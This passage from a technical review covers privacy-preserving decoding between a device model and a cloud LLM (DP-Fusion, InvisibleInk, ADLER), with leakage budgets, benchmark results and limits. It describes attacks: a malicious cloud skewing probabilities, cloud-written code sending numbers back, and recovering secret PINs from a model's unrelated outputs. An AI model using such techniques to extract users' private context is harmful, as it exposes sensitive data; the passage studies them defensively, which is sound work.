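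The formal guarantee is also weak at these settings. The reported ε values range from 16 to 66, and an ε of 16 allows the private text to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to almost nine million. The attacks did badly, but the proof doesn't rule out a better attack succeeding.

The guarantee covers only the marked text, and an ordinary tagging program missed 3.9% of the sensitive items in these cases. Medical records are harder to mark because almost any symptom can be revealing. A cautious user would have to mark the whole record, and the public distribution would then be what the model predicts from the question alone.

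### InvisibleInk

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates artificial documents that resemble a private collection, such as hospital discharge notes. For each new token, the model runs once without any private document to produce public logits, and once with each of B private documents to produce private logits. The program subtracts the public logits from each set of private logits, clips every difference to the range from −C to C, and averages the differences over the B documents. It then adds the average to the public logits and samples a token from the result.

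The subtraction is the main improvement over earlier work, which clipped the private logits directly. Logits depend mostly on grammar and general knowledge, which need no protection. The differences vary about a tenth as much as the full logits, so a clipping limit of about 1 leaves nearly all of them intact, whereas the earlier method needed a limit of about 8.

The program also restricts sampling to a list of likely tokens that doesn't depend on the private documents. It sets the threshold at the public model's k-th highest logit minus 2C/B, which is low enough to include any token that one private document could have lifted into the top k. Subtracting 2C/B adds only about ten tokens.

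Over T tokens at temperature τ, the privacy cost is at most

ρ = T · C² / (2 · B² · τ²)

Here ρ limits a family of Rényi divergences, and smaller values mean more privacy. For 200 tokens with C = 1 and τ = 1, averaging over eight documents (B = 8) gives a ρ of about 1.6. If a user asks about a single medical record, B = 1 and ρ rises to 100.

Restoring the original guarantee would require cutting C to one eighth of its value. The record could then change the odds between two drugs by a factor of at most 1.28. In the hospital example, where the public odds favour glucose over naloxone by 2.5 to 1, the resulting odds would still favour glucose by almost 2 to 1. InvisibleInk works well when many people's documents can mask one another, which isn't possible with a single record.

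On medical notes, Vinod and colleagues matched the quality of the earlier method with about an eighth of the computation. At ε = 10, their texts scored roughly 71 to 74% on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble real ones. Texts written without private notes scored 68.6%, so the notes added only a few points.

### Why a limit on the answer may not cover the messages

Both methods assume that the attacker sees only the finished text. DP-Fusion's threat model explicitly excludes access to logits or output probabilities, and InvisibleInk relies on a trusted operator who holds all the private documents. In fused decoding, however, the suspected attacker is the cloud, which takes part in the decoding.

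Work on two-party privacy sets a stricter standard. *Separating Key Agreement and Computational Differential Privacy* (2023) requires the guarantee to hold for each party's "view", which *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines as everything that party sees while the protocol runs. In fused decoding, the cloud's view includes the whole transcript.

A limit on the transcript also covers any answer that the cloud computes from it, because further processing can't weaken the guarantee, but a limit on the answer doesn't cover the transcript. For example, a device might mix its distribution with a public one, as in DP-Fusion, but upload the mixture instead of drawing a token from it. A cloud that knows the public distribution could subtract it, as it can with fused probabilities, and see that the record favours naloxone. DP-Fusion's proof depends on releasing one random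 token, so it doesn't apply to this upload, although the audit by Zhang and colleagues treats DP-Fusion as a control on uploaded distributions.

Edge-side fusion comes closer to what the proof needs, because the device sends only the tokens of the answer. If the device drew those tokens at random from DP-Fusion's mixtures, the limit on what the answer leaks would also cover the messages. The guarantee depends on that randomness, so it would not hold if the device always took the most probable token, as the audit did. Edge-side fusion also needs a round trip for every token, which ADLER avoids.

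### How ADLER exchanges messages

ADLER stands for "answer-only decoding with ledgered exponential reweighting". The device sends the public query once, and the two sides then repeat these steps.

1. The cloud runs the large model on the query and the answer so far, and streams the continuation that results from always taking the most probable token. With each token it sends the top-K tokens and their probabilities. In most of the tests, K was 64 and each block had up to eight tokens.
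2. At each position, the device combines the cloud's probabilities with evidence from the small model, which has read the private context, and draws its own token at random.
3. If its token matches the cloud's, the device moves on to the next position in the block without sending anything.
4. When a token differs, or the block ends, the device sends the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there.

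In the earlier example, a user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. Assume that each word is one token. The cloud streams "It depends on your balance", but the device draws "Yes" and sends it. The cloud then streams "Yes, the transfer is possible", and the device's draws match until the last word, where it draws "covered". It sends "Yes, the transfer is covered". Both messages the cloud has received are beginnings of the answer on the user's screen.

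The device never sends the small model's probabilities or any token it considered and dropped. The cloud learns where the device disagreed with it, but could work that out anyway by comparing its own stream with the answer.

Streaming the most probable tokens also avoids the accounting problem with random drafts, because the device draws its token the same way regardless of what the cloud has streamed. Yuan and colleagues prove that this does not reduce speed, because the device's token matches a fixed draft as often as the best accept-or-reject scheme would allow.

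How many messages this saves depends on how often the two sides agree. At 90% agreement per token, a block of eight yields 5.7 tokens per request on average. In the maths tests, blocks of eight cut the average number of requests per answer from 292 to 52 and left every answer unchanged. With a 100-millisecond round trip, the researchers estimate that communication would take 5.4 seconds per answer instead of 29.6.

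### Why the messages contain nothing beyond the answer

The proof shows that someone who never saw the private context could reconstruct every message using only the public query, the cloud's random choices and the finished answer.

The cloud's first block depends only on the query and its own random choices, so the person can reproduce it. Laying the block beside the finished answer shows where the two first differ, or that they match to the end of the block. This fixes the device's first message, which is the answer up to that point. The cloud's next block depends on the same query and random choices plus that message, so the person can reproduce it too, and so on to the last message. In symbols,

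I(X; T | V, R, Y) = 0

Someone who already has the public query V, the cloud's randomness R and the answer Y learns nothing more about the private context X from the transcript T.

The argument doesn't depend on how the device combines the two models, so it holds for any fusion rule. It also holds against a malicious cloud that returns false probabilities, because those replies still depend only on information the cloud already has. But false replies can change the answer. A cloud might return nearly equal probabilities for many tokens, which would let the private context decide which one the device draws. The messages would still contain only the answer, but that answer might reveal more about the private context.

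An answer can reveal more than a reader can detect. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested this on routine texts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with personal facts in its context. A language model that judged only the text did 0.058 better than chance at inferring facts such as health conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs did 0.319 better than chance. The user therefore needs a limit on leakage from the answer as well as from the messages.

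### The leakage budget

ADLER's device keeps a running account for each answer. It first builds a public reference distribution from the cloud's top-K probabilities, spreading the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens so that none has a probability of zero. It then shifts the reference towards the private evidence:

new probability ∝ reference probability · e^(λ · score)

For the maths problems, a token's score depends on how much the private context raises its log-probability in the small model. For document questions, the score moves the reference towards the small model's full prediction. The strength λ ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 0 leaves the reference unchanged.

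For each token, the device chooses the largest λ for which the KL divergence of the new distribution from the public reference fits within the remaining budget. It then subtracts that divergence from the budget and draws the token. Once the budget is used up, it draws the rest of the answer from the reference.

Suppose the reference distribution is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the full shift would give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). This shift uses 0.63 nats, so a budget of 4 nats would cover six such tokens. If only 0.18 nats remained, the device would have to use λ = 0.5, and naloxone would get a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.7.

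The charges add up to at most the budget, so the budget limits the mutual information between the private context and the whole transcript. The device computes the charges itself from what the cloud actually sent, so a malicious cloud can't make the leakage exceed this limit.

### What four nats protect

A random six-digit code carries ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. The budget needed for an attacker to guess it with probability r is at least

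r · ln(r / 0.000001) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r) / 0.999999)

At r = 0.336, the two terms are 4.28 and −0.27, which add up to 4.00. A budget of 4 nats therefore caps the chance of a correct guess at about 0.34. To cap it at one in a thousand, the budget has to be below 0.006 nats.

The chance can be as high as one in three, even though the budget is less than a third of 13.8 nats, because the budget limits an average. An answer that revealed the entire code about a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, could stay within it. Differential privacy with ε = 4 and δ = 0 relative to the same reference would be far stricter, because it would cap the chance at e⁴ in a million, or about 0.005%.

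ADLER can also measure leakage by Rényi divergence. With order 2, a budget of 4 would cap the chance of guessing the code at about 0.7%, because the square of that chance can't exceed e⁴ divided by a million. But the same shift in probabilities would consume more of the budget, so the device could use less of the private evidence. All the experiments used the KL version.

Many private facts have far fewer possible values than a six-digit code. A diagnosis that is equally likely to be any of 50 conditions carries 3.9 nats, so a 4-nat budget does not rule out revealing it completely. A test result that is equally likely to be positive or negative carries 0.69 nats, and keeping the chance of guessing it below 60% would take a budget of 0.02 nats.

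### Results on maths problems

Yuan and colleagues took their maths problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school exercises, and replaced the numbers with placeholders in the cloud's copy. The cloud ran Qwen2.5-7B, and the device ran a model from the same family with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the share of 300 problems answered correctly, averaged over three runs, with answers accepted in several common formats.

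| Method | 0.5B small model | 1.5B small model | Average charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |
| Small model alone | 0.41 | 0.67 | – |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 0.02 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Program written by the cloud | 0.69 | 0.69 | – |
| ADLER, no cap | 0.83 | 0.85 | 72 and 52 |
| Full problem uploaded | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |

Without a cap, ADLER doubles the accuracy of the smaller device model and comes close to the accuracy of uploading everything. This is strong evidence that the two models complement each other, since the device model has the numbers that the large model lacks but reasons badly about them on its own.

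With a budget of 16 nats, the benefit disappears, and the pair does much worse than the small model alone, which sends nothing to the cloud. The device uses up its budget early in the solution and then has to follow a model that receives only placeholders. In a single run with the 0.5B model and a stricter answer format, accuracy was 0.01 at 16 nats, 0.06 at 32, 0.49 at 64 and 0.75 without a cap.

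The large charges are hard to avoid because a worked solution repeats the private numbers. Numerals made up 16% of the tokens but accounted for 30% of the charge with the 0.5B model and 43% with the 1.5B model. An average charge of 72 nats is more than the information in five six-digit codes. The uncapped protocol keeps hidden messages from leaking the numbers, but the cloud can read many of those numbers in the answer.

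### A program that runs on the device

For arithmetic, the user can get much of the benefit of the cloud model while disclosing only the masked problem. For example, the device might send "Ana buys N₁ boxes of N₂ pens and gives away N₃. How many are left?" The cloud writes a short Python function that returns N₁ · N₂ − N₃. The device fills in the real numbers, runs the function and shows the user the result, without sending anything back. The exchange takes one request.

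This method solved 69% of the problems. Of 900 programs, 20 failed to run and 258 gave a wrong answer. ADLER did better by 14 and 16 percentage points with the two device models, or by 8 and 10 under the stricter scoring. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote the wrong programs, so a better cloud model would probably narrow the gap.

The device must run the program without network access, or a malicious cloud could write a program that sends the numbers back. The original runs didn't block the network, so the researchers ran all 3,600 recorded programs again in isolation, and every answer stayed the same. The private information must also fit into placeholders. A program can add up bank payments, but no obvious function would choose a drug from a page of clinical notes.

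### Results on private documents

The results are much weaker for questions about documents. Yuan and colleagues used two collections, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue, in which the answer depends on facts from several passages. The cloud received either the question alone or the question with a few relevant passages that a search program had picked. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

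The post-edit column shows another method that discloses only the public query. The cloud model drafts an answer from that query, and the small model corrects the draft on the device using the private document.

| Collection and public query | Small model | Cloud alone | Small model alone | ADLER, no cap | Post-edit | Full upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA, question | 0.5B | 0.262 | 0.221 | 0.276 | 0.236 | 0.428 |
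| 2WikiMQA, question | 1.5B | 0.262 | 0.348 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.428 |
| 2WikiMQA, with passages | 0.5B | 0.343 | 0.221 | 0.294 | 0.269 | 0.428 |
| 2WikiMQA, with passages | 1.5B | 0.343 | 0.348 | 0.318 | 0.343 | 0.428 |
| MuSiQue, question | 0.5B | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.354 |
| MuSiQue, question | 1.5B | 0.097 | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.354 |
| MuSiQue, with passages | 0.5B | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.172 | 0.354 |
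| MuSiQue, with passages | 1.5B | 0.218 | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.354 |

ADLER didn't significantly beat both models working alone in any row. With the 1.5B model on 2WikiMQA, it scored slightly lower than that model alone. ADLER did beat both on HotpotQA, a third collection, scoring 0.382 compared with 0.300 for the cloud model and 0.266 for the 0.5B model. But the team had looked at those test questions during development, so this result is weaker evidence.

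ADLER did better than post-editing with the 0.5B model, but the two were statistically indistinguishable with the 1.5B model. A user with the larger device model could therefore have post-edited instead and disclosed nothing.

Leakage budgets are less restrictive here because the answers are short. With the 0.5B model, the median answer used 10 nats. A cap of 16 nats lowered ADLER's score on MuSiQue questions without passages only from 0.158 to 0.157. But a six-digit code contains less than 16 nats of information, so the cap does not guarantee that a secret of that size stays private.

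### Where the guarantees stop

The proof covers what the messages contain but not when they arrive. The device may take longer to process some private contexts than others, and the cloud can measure the delay before each message. Yuan and colleagues do not protect against this.

Budgets also add up when a user asks several questions about the same document. Three answers with a budget of 4 nats each allow 12 nats of leakage in total, which is more than the 9.2 nats in a four-digit PIN. The device should therefore keep a running total of leakage for each document.

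Experiments on a single model show how quickly small leaks can accumulate. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a secret PIN and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it, then ran their own copy of the model with different candidate PINs to find which made the remaining lists most likely. In a trial with 12 PINs, they recovered none exactly from up to three lists per PIN. In the main test, they used about 20 lists and recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities.

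Reducing the leak per query only slows down an attacker who can query repeatedly. *Bits Leaked per Query* proves that the number of queries needed to reduce the error rate to ε is at least ln(1/ε) divided by the information leaked per query, in nats. At 0.5 nats per query, a 1% error rate takes at least ten queries, and halving the leak roughly doubles that minimum.

ADLER is also not ready for everyday use, because commercial interfaces offer only some of the features it needs. The accuracy results come from one model family, with a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for the cloud model, and the network times are estimates. A much stronger cloud model might contribute more to the answers but also infer more from them.
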